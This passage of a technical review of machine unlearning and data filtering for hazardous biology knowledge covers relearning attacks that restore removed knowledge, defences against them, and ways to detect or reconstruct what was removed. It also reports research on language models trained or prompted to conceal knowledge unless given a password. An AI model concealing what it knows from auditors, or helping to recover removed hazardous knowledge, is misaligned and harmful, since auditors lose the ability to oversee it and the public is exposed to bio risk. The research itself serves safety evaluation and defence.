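Changing the language had less effect in the same study. Gupta and colleagues asked the questions in seven other languages, without any tricks, and counted leaks in only 2.95% of replies. But they detected leaks by looking for words shared with the reference answer, which could miss a correct answer written in another script, and they found no leaks in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. By contrast, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) tested a different unlearning method on a multilingual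 version of TOFU and found that forgetting could look successful in one language and fail in another.

### Whether durable removal can be cheap

Bruce Lee concludes from the Korean experiment that removing a skill properly means rebuilding the structure that supports it, which should take more compute the more structure has to change. If so, the search for an unlearning method that takes little compute and withstands a determined attacker may be misguided, and the goal itself "may be incoherent". Damaging the model enough to break the structure is necessary for removal but does not guarantee it.

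The essay allows some exceptions. Future networks might be sparse enough for people to understand and edit directly. Developers could also train a model so that certain content is stored in weights they can later delete. Low-effort suppression may be enough where the likely attackers are weak.

Since then, some cheap methods have done surprisingly well. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, studied the directions in which a model's activations vary. A few dominant directions account for most of the variation and are common to many texts. A long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes the activations along the dominant directions, and that relearning mostly reverses those same changes, often by more than 90%. Using a simplified model of training, they derive roughly how much of the change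 along a given direction an attack will reverse:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × variance along that direction × number of attack steps)

Here c is a positive constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time the attack has reversed 90% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 2% along the second.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), therefore ignores the dominant directions when calculating what to change. They combined it with collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), a 2025 method by Sondej and Yang that removes the dominant directions from each update to the weights. The base method in the table, MLP Breaking, pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, which scored 64.0% on the WMDP biology questions and 65.1% on MMLU before unlearning, and the attack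 was Deeb and Roger's.

| Method | Biology score after removal | Biology score after the attack | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

With both additions, the model still scored close to chance after an attack that had defeated every method Deeb and Roger tried in 2024, and its general performance barely changed. Most of the improvement came from CIR, since MCU made little difference without it. The results on the cybersecurity questions were similar but weaker. After the attack, the model scored 31.6% with both additions and 37.2% with CIR alone, compared with 57.6% before any removal.

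This is progress, and it counts against the strongest version of Lee's claim, that no low-compute method can withstand fine-tuning. But it doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Deeb and Roger warned that their attack could miss knowledge if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, because learning to uncover one fact would not then help uncover the others. MCU may hide knowledge this way, since Xiao and colleagues say that the minor directions hold information specific to individual examples.

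Xiao and colleagues also gave their attacker a small budget and only related facts to train on, whereas Lee and colleagues let theirs train on the removed material itself for millions of tokens. By Xiao and colleagues' formula, 100 times as many steps would reverse 90% of the change along the weaker direction too. They argue separately that the attack would still not reliably restore the minor directions, because updates from different examples tend to cancel out, but this argument also relies on a simplified account of training. They did not test jailbreaks or lower-precision storage, and their main results include no model trained without the hazardous facts.

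For now, removing hazardous knowledge with little compute seems achievable against an attacker who has a few hundred related facts, but it is unproven against one who has a large collection of the hazardous material itself. Developers of open-weight models have to plan for the stronger attacker.

Most of the support for Lee's argument comes from very small models. Even a counterexample in a small model means that a developer of a large one cannot assume that matching outputs makes a removal durable. But the experiment does not show how much relearning speed would differ in a model with hundreds of billions of weights, or how much damage such a model would need. Lee expects the necessary damage to depend on the skill, the model's size and the length of its training, which varied widely even among the models tested. The bilingual model was trained on about 20 tokens per weight, and Gemma-2-2B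 on many hundreds.

Korean is also an unusual thing to remove because it made up half of the bilingual model's training data and is easy to tell apart from English. Hazardous biology is a tiny part of what a large model reads, so there may be less structure to remove, but it is closely connected to the biology that a developer wants to keep. The small models cannot show which of these differences matters more.

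## How well a model that never learned the content resists being taught it

Suppose an unlearning method met the definition perfectly, with ε and δ both zero, and the retrained model had seen none of the hazardous material. Any attack would then succeed on the unlearned model exactly as often as on the retrained one. The method's protection would therefore depend on how hard it is to teach the subject to a model that never learned it. Researchers can measure that without unlearning anything, by training a model on filtered data and then attacking it.

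### Filtering biology out of a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The final phase, covering the last 50 billion tokens, had a larger share of scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and practice questions. The researchers trained one model on all of this text, and for the others they removed documents that might teach the biology in WMDP.

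The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from WMDP's forget set of biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the training data. The rest go to a small classifier, which selects the ones to remove. Few documents reach the classifier, so filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

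The "strong filter" skipped the classifier and removed every document that the list of terms flagged, 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak filter" did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the final one, removing 4.96%. On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of those it flagged were relevant. The filtered models are therefore close to the comparison that Triantafillou and colleagues propose, a model trained without any example of the subject, but they differ from it because some relevant documents probably got through and the filter also removed many harmless ones.

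| Model | All WMDP biology questions | Questions without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |

The last column leaves out questions that three other models could all answer from the four options alone. Such shortcuts matter because always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the full test. On the remaining 868 questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 percentage points above chance and the filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above it, so filtering removed about half of the advantage. In a harder version of the test, where the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did little harm elsewhere. The weak-filter model scored 44.7% on MMLU, compared with 45.7% for the unfiltered model.

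Filtering at Anthropic also had a partial effect. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported a 33% drop in accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to random guessing.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked their models by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 papers in WMDP's forget set. The attack made two passes through the papers, totaling about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The longest comparable attack in the earlier studies they list ran for 3,000 steps. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models protected after training by circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. When they fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles instead, the filtered models' biology scores did not change, but circuit breaking quickly stopped working.

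A different attack got further with much less training. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, fine-tuned the strong-filter model on 1,020 of the WMDP biology questions and tested it on 255 others. Its score rose from 41% to 62% after about 126 steps of six questions each. At the same learning rate, versions of Llama 3.1 8B treated with various unlearning methods passed 60% after 20 to 66 steps. The filtered model still lasted longest, but it took only two to six times as many steps.

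That result probably overstates how much biology the model learned. The unfiltered model from the same experiment scored only 53%, so the attack raised the filtered model's score above that of a model trained on all the removed documents. Training on the benchmark's own questions presumably also taught it how the question writers phrase correct answers. At a third of that learning rate, the model reached only 48% after 510 steps.

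### Hazardous text in the prompt

An attacker may not need to train the model. O'Brien and colleagues made 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set and asked them both "closed-book", with the question alone, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well on the open-book test because they could use facts in the prompt that they had not learned in training.

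Circuit breaking made the models much worse at using the abstracts, so combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than filtering alone. None of the defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

If retrained models can use a hazardous document in the prompt, the indistinguishability standard requires unlearned models to do so nearly as often, through the lower of its two (ε, δ) inequalities. Training a model to ignore such documents therefore makes it distinguishable from a retrained one, which may be an improvement for biosecurity.

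The open-book test does not show that the models gave anyone much help. The researchers designed the questions to be easy for a non-expert who had the abstract, and they point out that a person who can find a document can usually read it. The danger is greater with a model that can combine many papers and explain them to a novice, which these small models could not do well. A company running a closed service could use the same ability by filtering the training data and then giving approved researchers a version that can search a restricted database.

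### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Unlike the models discussed so far, protein language models train on proteins, written as strings of letters with one letter for each amino acid. They learn to predict letters that the developer has masked. Scientists use them for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein, but they cannot answer a question in English or explain a procedure. Developers usually release the weights, and some leave viral sequences out of the training data as a precaution.

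Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested that precaution in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute and several partners. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, on about 315 billion tokens. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.11%.

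The filtered models were worse than the unfiltered ones at predicting viral proteins and about as good on others. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. The researchers measured how well each model's ranking of mutations correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Between the smallest and largest models, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 when the training data contained no viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. Much of the loss came from a single family of viruses, and several other families showed almost none.

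Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the sequences they had removed. They counted a model as recovered once it matched an unfiltered model of the same size. For the largest model, recovering the ability to predict masked letters took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI, and cost $47 to $79. The recovered models were slightly worse on non-viral proteins than before, but the loss was small compared with what they regained.

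Some of the ability also came back without the removed data. After fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, the largest filtered model closed 63% of its original gap on one collection of viral measurements and 33% on another. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one remained behind. Scale, an AI data company, and its research partners reported that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences, despite filtering. Both findings support Barez and colleagues' concern that a model can rebuild missing knowledge from harmless material.

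### Why one study reports resistance and the other recovery

O'Brien and colleagues present filtering as a strong safeguard, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that it is not durable. Yet their attacks took similar amounts of computing. As a rule of thumb, training needs six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

6 × 6.9 billion weights × 305 million tokens ≈ 13 billion billion operations

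Recovery in the largest protein model took 14 to 24 billion billion computing operations. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of the attack on the language model would cost about $50 if the attacker already had the papers. They also interpret the earlier experiment as showing that up to 10,000 training steps are enough to restore what filtering had removed. Teaching the language model the missing subject took less than a thousandth of the roughly 15,600 GPU-hours used to train it originally.

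The two groups used different standards. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with safeguards that developers add after training and found that filtering lasted far longer. They concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, because anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. Maiwald and colleagues measured what full recovery required but did not test any unlearned protein models, so their result is compatible with the finding that filtering is harder to reverse than unlearning.

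The attackers also had different data. The strong filter removed roughly 35 million documents from the main phase of the language model's training, and the attacker had 24,453 papers to replace them. The attacker in the protein study trained on up to 1.4 billion tokens of the removed sequences themselves. Such access is realistic for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public, but the study doesn't account for the work of finding and preparing them.

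The tests of recovery differ as well. The main test for protein models is how well they predict masked letters in viral proteins, which is also what the fine-tuning trains them to do. WMDP tests knowledge of particular facts, and a language model may need to read a fact many times before it can use it to choose an answer. Size could matter too, because recovery took more fine-tuning with each increase in model size from 150 million to 3 billion weights. But Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and a trend among protein models is weak evidence about language models. The protein result can't be used to predict how quickly a language model would relearn biology.

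### Making a model harder to teach than one that never learned

A model that never learned a subject has no particular resistance to learning it. Some researchers try to add resistance when they remove a subject from a model. If the resulting model resists relearning much more than one retrained without the subject, that difference also makes the two distinguishable.

Rosati and colleagues study defences that slow training down. The main idea is curvature, which describes how sharply a model's error changes as its weights move. Suppose the error depends on two numbers, u and v, that should both be zero:

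error = ½ × (c × u² + v²)

A training step of size η multiplies u by (1 − ηc) and v by (1 − η). If c = 1, a step size of 1 brings both to zero in one step. If c = 10,000, any step size above 0.0002 makes u grow. At or below that limit, v needs at least about 11,500 steps to fall to a tenth of its starting value. The high curvature in u therefore limits how fast an attacker can learn v.

The SpecDef method creates high curvature without changing the model's answers. It multiplies the strongest directions in a few of the weight matrices by a large factor, α, and adds layers that cancel the effect. This is like replacing a weight of 2 with two weights, 20,000 and 0.0001, whose product is still 2. Adding 0.001 to the smaller weight now changes the product by 20.

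One test of SpecDef used a version of Llama 3.1 8B whose knowledge of the WMDP biology questions had been suppressed by another method. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's score above 60% in 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every attack broke the model within a few steps, and its accuracy stayed at about 20%. Before any attack, SpecDef had almost no effect on general performance. But it also prevents harmless fine-tuning, one of the main reasons people download open-weight models.

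This defence also fails against an attacker who understands it. Rosati and colleagues prove that an attacker who makes the model k times as large can reduce α to its k-th root, so tripling the size would reduce an α of a million to a hundred. In a test on a small model, undoing an α of 10 million took about ten times as many weights and made each training step nearly three times slower. The proof applies to a broad class of defences that raise curvature through the weights, and they argue that no other method gives unlimited control over curvature. They think such defences are useful mainly against accidents, such as a company removing a safeguard through routine fine-tuning.

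Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that distorting the curvature is not enough on its own to make a model resist harmful training. A small training step reduces the error by roughly the step size times the square of the gradient's length, so a gradient a tenth as long reduces the error by about a hundredth as much per step. Their method, BECON, estimates how much a single step of harmful training would help the attacker and trains the model to make that gain small, while also distorting the curvature.

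Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model, scored 26% on the WMDP biology questions after unlearning with NPO, whether or not BECON was added. Fine-tuning on 60 samples from the forget set raised the score to 63% with NPO alone and to 36% with BECON added. In another test, three passes of relearning raised the score to 51% with NPO alone and left it at 26% with BECON added.

These improvements are large, but the attack was small. BECON did much worse under longer training in a separate experiment, in which Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to comply with harmful requests. After five passes through the attacker's data, 1% of the model's responses were harmful. After 100 passes, 52.5% were, compared with 54.9% and 55.8% for two older defences. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that BECON slows harmful training but does not prevent it. They compare it with other defences, so their results do not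 show that it makes a model harder to teach than one that never learned the subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on a filtered model by teaching it falsehoods. They had a language model rewrite the papers in the forget set with incorrect biology, then added the false versions to the final phase of training. This slightly slowed the fine-tuning attack as measured by multiple-choice questions, but it often raised the model's scores on other tests. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the model familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the tests, and that thousands of unrelated errors did not form a coherent false belief.

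Suppression during pretraining has worked better. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, pretrained models on filtered text and used rounds of gradient ascent during training to suppress medical knowledge. They then fine-tuned the models on papers from PubMed, a database of medical research, until the models could predict unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model. At one billion weights, this took more than 20 times as many tokens as it did for a model trained on filtered text without gradient ascent. Larger models also offered a better trade-off between this resistance and performance on the text the developer wanted to keep.

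This is direct evidence that a developer can make a model more resistant than one that never learned the content. But a factor of 20 may not be enough. If it also applied to the 6.9-billion-weight language model, the cost of an attack would rise only from $50 to about $1,000. The data might be a bigger obstacle, because the attacker would have to train on about 6 billion tokens instead of 305 million. That is roughly 40 times the length of WMDP's forget set, although an attacker might be able to reuse the same papers many times. Medicine is also a far broader subject than the biology that worries biosecurity experts, so the factor for that biology could be quite different.

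### What the retrained model is worth as a standard

Most unlearning methods leave a model far less resistant to relearning than a retrained model. UNDO matched retraining only in small models, and with most other methods the model relearns the content after tens or hundreds of training steps. If an unlearned model is less resistant than a retrained one, its weights still contain something an attacker can recover, so matching the retrained model is a sensible minimum.

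How much protection data filtering offers depends on what the attacker lacks. Computing power is a minor obstacle because it costs only $50 to $80. Getting the data can be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that even WMDP's fairly harmless material was expensive to produce, and that a truly hazardous collection would probably require rarer expertise. Data on viral proteins, however, are mostly free. Attackers also need less skill than they used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* warns that language models can help people remove the safeguards from biological models, and says data filtering slows or deters attackers but doesn't block them.

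Filtering protects even less against behaviour that requires no special facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-weight model that another group had trained without toxic and harmful text. It was only slightly harder than an unfiltered model to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt. They suggest filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get from only a small part of its training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or obedience.

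For the worst hazards, the retrained model may therefore be too low a standard. A developer could match it perfectly and still publish a model that someone with two GPUs could train on the right papers in less than a day. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the most capable biological models or to the data needed to retrain them. Their results give some support to controlling data, because models trained on some virus families did not readily become good at predicting proteins from the families that the filter had removed.

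## What traces of removal reveal, and when hiding them matters

Traces of removal in a language model can reveal three things: that the developer removed something, which subject or item it was, and the content itself. A redacted letter can reveal the same things. The black bar shows that something is missing, and the words around it may show what kind of thing it was, such as a person's name. Someone with the original page and a strong light might read what is underneath.

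Privacy can require a company to hide all three. An employer who learns that a hospital deleted a job applicant's notes can tell that the applicant was a patient there, even without reading the notes. With hazardous knowledge, the danger lies mainly in the content. If it does no harm for people to know that a developer removed a subject, one of the main reasons for imitating a retrained model no longer applies.

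### Detecting that a model has undergone unlearning

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider can tell from a model's responses that it has undergone unlearning. They used RMU and NPO to remove knowledge of the hazardous subjects in WMDP from four open-weight models with between 7 and 34 billion parameters. They then put the same questions to the original and unlearned versions and trained a small neural network to identify which version wrote each response.

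Some tests gave the network the text of the answer, converted into a list of numbers by another language model. Others gave it the last activations before the model computes its token probabilities. An outsider can normally read those activations only if the weights are public.

Questions about the removed subjects make detection easy because unlearned models often answer them incoherently. The researchers also tested questions from MMLU and requests from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, to which the unlearned models reply fluently. They report over 90% detection accuracy on these unrelated prompts. But the detailed results summarised in Papernotes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* vary greatly with the unlearning method and the information available to the network.

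After NPO, the network could correctly label 99 to 100% of Zephyr-7B's answers from their text alone, whatever the question was about, because NPO had degraded the model's writing in general. RMU changes only a few layers and is harder to spot. The table shows the network's accuracy on RMU from text alone, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Answers used to train the network | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
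|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | WMDP only | 95.5% | 51.8% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Half WMDP, half MMLU | 93.2% | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| Yi-34B | Half WMDP, half MMLU | 94.4% | 95.8% | 87.5% |

A network trained only on answers about the removed subjects performed close to chance on answers about other subjects, presumably because it had learned to recognise incoherence. It learned subtler signs when trained on a mixture of both kinds of answer.

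On MMLU questions, the same test was 54% accurate for Zephyr-7B, the smallest model, and 77% accurate for Qwen2.5-14B, according to Wizwand's *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)*, an online table of results. Chen and colleagues conclude that removal is easier to detect in larger models. Four models from different families are weak evidence for that, and accuracy was slightly lower for the model with 14 billion weights than for the one with 8 billion. Detection from activations was generally more than 90% accurate for all four models, so any effect of size matters mostly to someone who sees only text.

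An observer can also combine the network's classifications of many answers, so low accuracy on a single answer does not mean that a removal is hidden. If the network's errors were independent and equally common for both kinds of model, a majority vote over 25 MMLU answers would identify an unlearned Llama 3.1 8B more than 99% of the time. For Zephyr-7B, the observer would need about a thousand answers. Real errors are probably not independent, so the observer would need more answers than these estimates suggest.

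The experiment compared unlearned models with their originals, but indistinguishability concerns how they differ from a retrained model, and the two comparisons could give different results. An outsider also needs labelled answers from both kinds of model to train the network, and may have to get them from models other than the one being tested. Chen and colleagues describe accuracy across models as high in their conference slides, but according to Papernotes, networks trained on Llama 3.1 8B transferred poorly.

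It is also unclear whether the network detects unlearning itself or only the damage that unlearning does. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) raise this doubt about Chen and colleagues' work in *Seamless Deception*. They studied models that hide their knowledge of a subject, such as athletes or wars, from anyone who does not give a password. Some of these models were fine-tuned to do this, while others were only instructed to in their prompt.

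The researchers asked each model for short stories unrelated to the hidden subject. A classifier detected the models fine-tuned to hide the subject with more than 95% accuracy, even when it was trained on other models hiding other subjects. Its accuracy was at most 73% on the models instructed to hide the subject, even though it was trained on the same model it was tested on. The fine-tuned models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more, and this damage may explain much of why the classifier could detect them.

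In models with more than 70 billion weights, the classifier did no better than chance at detecting a hidden instruction. In a separate test of models with up to 32 billion weights, fine-tuning was easy to detect at every size. This fits with Chen and colleagues' results, because RMU and NPO also change the weights. A hidden instruction removes no knowledge, and anyone who has the weights can leave it out. It is mainly a problem for auditors of closed services, who might mistake it for removal.

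### Identifying the item and recovering it

Knowing that a developer removed something is of limited use to an attacker who doesn't know what it was. *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker could find out. An earlier draft, *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), describes the experiments in detail. In the main test, each of 101 copies of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights had unlearned one question and its answer. The attacker saw five questions and had to pick the one the model had unlearned, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

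The model's text revealed almost nothing. GPT-4 read its answers to all five questions and picked the right one 22.5% of the time. An attacker who used the probabilities the model assigned to each text did no better. But an attacker who had the weights and could measure how strongly further training on each question would change them succeeded 40.5% of the time. Comparing this effect on the weights that unlearning had changed with the effect on the other weights raised the success rate to 99%, or 98% with a thousand questions to choose from.

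The attacker could also succeed without a short list. In a test on 30 models that had each unlearned a fact about a public figure, the attacker narrowed down the person first and then the question, and found the right question among 2,878 for 27 of the models.

The highest figures depend on the attacker seeing exactly where the changes were. This was possible because Mou and colleagues did the unlearning with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that sits alongside the original ones. A developer could remove this advantage by merging the adapter into the original weights before release. An attacker with only the merged model would probably do about as well as the one who scored 40.5%, which is still twice the rate of guessing. An attacker who also had the original model, and compared the two models' errors, scored 49%.

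The item stood out more when the unlearning was more thorough: the attacker's pick led the runner-up by a wider margin when unlearning ran longer or covered more questions on the same topic. The researchers suggest that, for methods of this kind, removing an item thoroughly conflicts with hiding which item was removed, though they tested mainly one method, gradient difference, and no hazardous knowledge. Chen and colleagues did use WMDP in their tests. According to Papernotes, they could use simple statistics of a model's outputs to identify correctly whether a question belonged to the removed material more than 70% of the time.

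An attacker who sees only a model's text seems to learn much more from refusals than from plausible answers. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) report in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* that refusals alone let an attacker identify the removed names with 100% accuracy and reconstruct up to 95% of the removed questions. The attacker did not have the weights, the original model or the forget set. The task was easier than it would be in practice, because the data were invented and the attacker already had other questions that mentioned the right names. Still, GPT-4 did little better than guessing in Mou and colleagues' test, where the unlearned models gave plausible answers.

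These attacks can all succeed without recovering the missing answer. With personal data, the question alone can harm someone, but the answer may be recoverable too. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes from one unlearned model, because its scores for possible next tokens still contained the information.

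### When the removal is no secret

OpenAI has said publicly that it tried to keep hazardous biology out of its open-weight model. In its August 2025 model card, *gpt oss*, the company says it filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". It reused filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o. Wallace and colleagues add that OpenAI roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets.

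OpenAI filtered the data before training rather than using unlearning, but the disclosure would be much the same for either. Anyone who reads the card learns what subject OpenAI removed material on, though not which documents or facts. A classifier that detected the removal perfectly would add nothing to what the company has already published.

Hiding the removal would achieve little even if no model card disclosed it. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can guess that a cautious developer has tried to stop the model from giving it, and will find after a few questions that the model is no use.

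Matching a retrained model would not hide such a gap either. O'Brien and colleagues' weak-filter model nearly matched the unfiltered one on MMLU but fell well behind it on biology. The model had not undergone unlearning, yet anyone who compared the two sets of scores could see which subject was missing. An unlearned model that perfectly imitated it would reproduce the gap and hide only how the gap came about.

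A woman may want her address removed from a model. People do not expect a model to know a stranger's address, so they learn nothing when a model retrained without hers doesn't know it. Indistinguishability therefore hides the removal of a private fact much better than the removal of a well-known subject.

### When a trace could do harm

A trace of removal could make hazardous knowledge more dangerous if it revealed a threat that few people had recognised. Suppose a developer's advisers worry about a line of research that is not on any public list, so the developer removes knowledge of it from an open-weight model. Anyone who could work out exactly what was missing would learn what the advisers feared.

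No experiment has tested this argument on hazardous material. The closest support comes from Deepak and colleagues, who remark that identifying unlearned items may reveal the internal policies of a model's creators, and who give evidence that such identification is possible in small models. Their attacker chose from a list of topics or questions, so someone looking for an unrecognised threat would have to include it among the candidates. This is not very difficult for the many scientific subjects that have complete public lists, but those lists would not include an idea that nobody else has had.

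A developer can reduce this risk by removing more than the dangerous part. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter, for instance, also removed many harmless documents. Someone who reconstructed all the missing documents would still not know which ones had worried the researchers. But the model also loses harmless knowledge.

A trace might also help someone restore the removed knowledge. It could show which of many models is worth attacking, or where in a model the knowledge remains. Chen and colleagues found that RMU leaves its clearest traces in the layers it modified, which somewhat supports the second possibility.

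More direct evidence comes from *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026), which compared a model's activations on questions that name a subject with its activations on the same questions with the name removed. The differences pointed in similar directions across questions when the model had knowledge of the subject, and were scattered when it did not. In all ten models tested, this pattern separated questions about Harry Potter from questions about TOFU's invented authors.

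The researchers then applied five unlearning methods to three models, covering three subjects, measured the scatter, and attacked the resulting models in four ways. An attack that put examples in the prompt tended to succeed less when the scatter was greater. The rank correlation was about −0.5, where −1 would mean that more scatter always went with less success. For other attacks, different measures predicted success, and the direction of the relationship was not always the same.

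An attacker could therefore use activations to estimate roughly which removals are shallow, but would need to know which measure suits the planned attack. Peleg and colleagues did not test whether their measure reduces the effort any attack takes. They present it as a tool for evaluating unlearning without attacking the model, and developers could use it to find weak removals before release.

The money a trace could save looks small for an attacker who can fine-tune. Deeb and Roger's recovery attack needed some facts about the subject but no trace. If one attempt costs about $50, as it did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model, an attacker who had to try twenty models without knowing which had undergone unlearning would spend about $1,000. A trace that identified the right one would save most of that. The saving could matter to someone with very little money, but hiding the trace would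 not protect an open-weight model against the attackers who threaten it.

The evidence of harm is strongest where the same removal also covers personal data. Companies do remove both kinds of material. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card mentions filtering to reduce the personal information in the model's training data. Suppose a company put hazardous papers and a few people's medical records into one forget set and ran one unlearning method on all of it. The company might not mind people knowing about the papers. But Au and colleagues' results suggest that if the model refused questions about the records too, an outsider could discover whose they were.

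Hazardous knowledge and personal data can also overlap. If a model abruptly stops making sense when asked about one scientist, that may reveal that her work was in the hazardous set, even if she never asked for any removal. A developer could avoid much of this by removing personal data separately, with a method that leaves no unusual refusals or gibberish. Filtering personal data out before training is safer still, because the model never learns it.

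### The case for visible removal

Auditors, regulators and companies that build products on a model have reasons to want removal to be detectable. An auditor who knows that a developer removed a certain branch of biology knows which recovery attacks to try. Without that information, a low test score is hard to interpret, because the model may never have learned the subject, may have unlearned it, or may be following an instruction to hide it.

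Berta and Cerquitelli observe in *Eraserhead at SVELA* that tests of unlearning often require compute-intensive retraining and are unreliable for single examples. Ashok and colleagues conclude that auditors need the model's weights, because answers alone do not reliably show whether a large model is concealing something. Making removals undetectable also carries a risk. If a technique made unlearning look exactly like natural ignorance but left the knowledge recoverable, a company could use it to hide that knowledge from its auditors.

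But a trace is a poor substitute for documentation. RMU leaves a clear mark in a model's activations, yet Deeb and Roger's attack still recovered most of the original accuracy from models unlearned with it. The mark is evidence that somebody ran RMU, but it is little help in judging whether the knowledge is gone. A dishonest developer could even produce it deliberately by scrambling a model's activations on a subject without trying to stop the knowledge from coming back. An auditor has to attack the model to find out whether it is dangerous, and can do that whether or not the removal is visible.

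A written statement of what was removed is also more useful than a trace to companies that build on the model. A firm that makes software for hospital laboratories needs to know that a branch of microbiology is missing before it chooses a model, and it is unlikely to train a classifier to find out.

The strongest reason to make removal visible may be that it keeps ordinary scientists from being misled. Suppose a vaccine researcher asks a model about a pathogen whose details the developer removed. If the model responds that it has no reliable knowledge of the subject, she loses a few seconds and looks elsewhere. If it gives a fluent answer with the wrong facts, as models unlearned with NPO tend to do, she may plan an experiment around it. If it produces gibberish, she can at least tell that something is wrong, although she might not guess why.

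She can also work around a stated gap by putting the relevant paper in the prompt, unless the developer has trained the model to ignore such text.

### What a stated gap tells an attacker

Stating that a model lacks knowledge of a subject also helps attackers. They know not to trust its answers on that subject, and can go straight to another model, supply the missing papers or start fine-tuning. The statement also confirms that the developer considers the subject dangerous.

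Fluent errors might even offer some protection. A novice who unknowingly followed a wrong answer could waste months, whereas one who saw a refusal would look elsewhere. Nobody appears to have measured this effect. It would probably be weakest against skilled attackers, who can check an answer against the literature or a second model, and whose work others could download. The same errors would also reach every student, doctor and researcher who asked about the subject, and there are far more of them than attackers. For a subject that everyone already knows to be dangerous, misleading all of these users seems hard to justify for an uncertain benefit.

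The reply is stronger when the statement is precise. If a model's output discloses a gap each time a question touches removed material, anyone can map the boundary of the removal by asking enough questions. Au and colleagues needed up to 99.7% fewer questions than an exhaustive search, which suggests that this need not take many. If the developer had removed a few unlisted items and wanted to keep them secret, mapping the boundary would reveal which items they were.

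A developer can limit how much a warning reveals by naming only the affected field. A biologist needs to know that the model is unreliable on, say, a family of viruses, but not which papers caused the concern. The model would then have to give the same warning across the whole field, even on harmless questions it could have answered, which would make it less useful. Auditors do need an itemised list, which the developer can give them in confidence.

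## Whether natural-looking ignorance competes with durable removal

Making a model look naturally ignorant of a subject could hinder durable removal in three ways. Training for one goal might partly undo the other. The two goals might also compete for a developer's limited computing power, or for researchers' time and for space in the benchmarks they use to compare methods.

### The objectives

A model that never learned a subject looks naturally ignorant of it and is also slow to learn it, so natural-looking ignorance and durable removal are compatible. The fresh copy in the Korean experiment also had both properties. The goals necessarily conflict only if the developer wants a model much harder to teach than one retrained without the subject, because that difference would reveal the removal.

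Methods that modify an existing model may still run into a conflict in practice. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, argue that forgetting should mean different things for different purposes. Their method, SCRUB, starts from a copy of an image classifier and trains it to disagree with the original on the forget set but agree with it on the retain set. It minimises:

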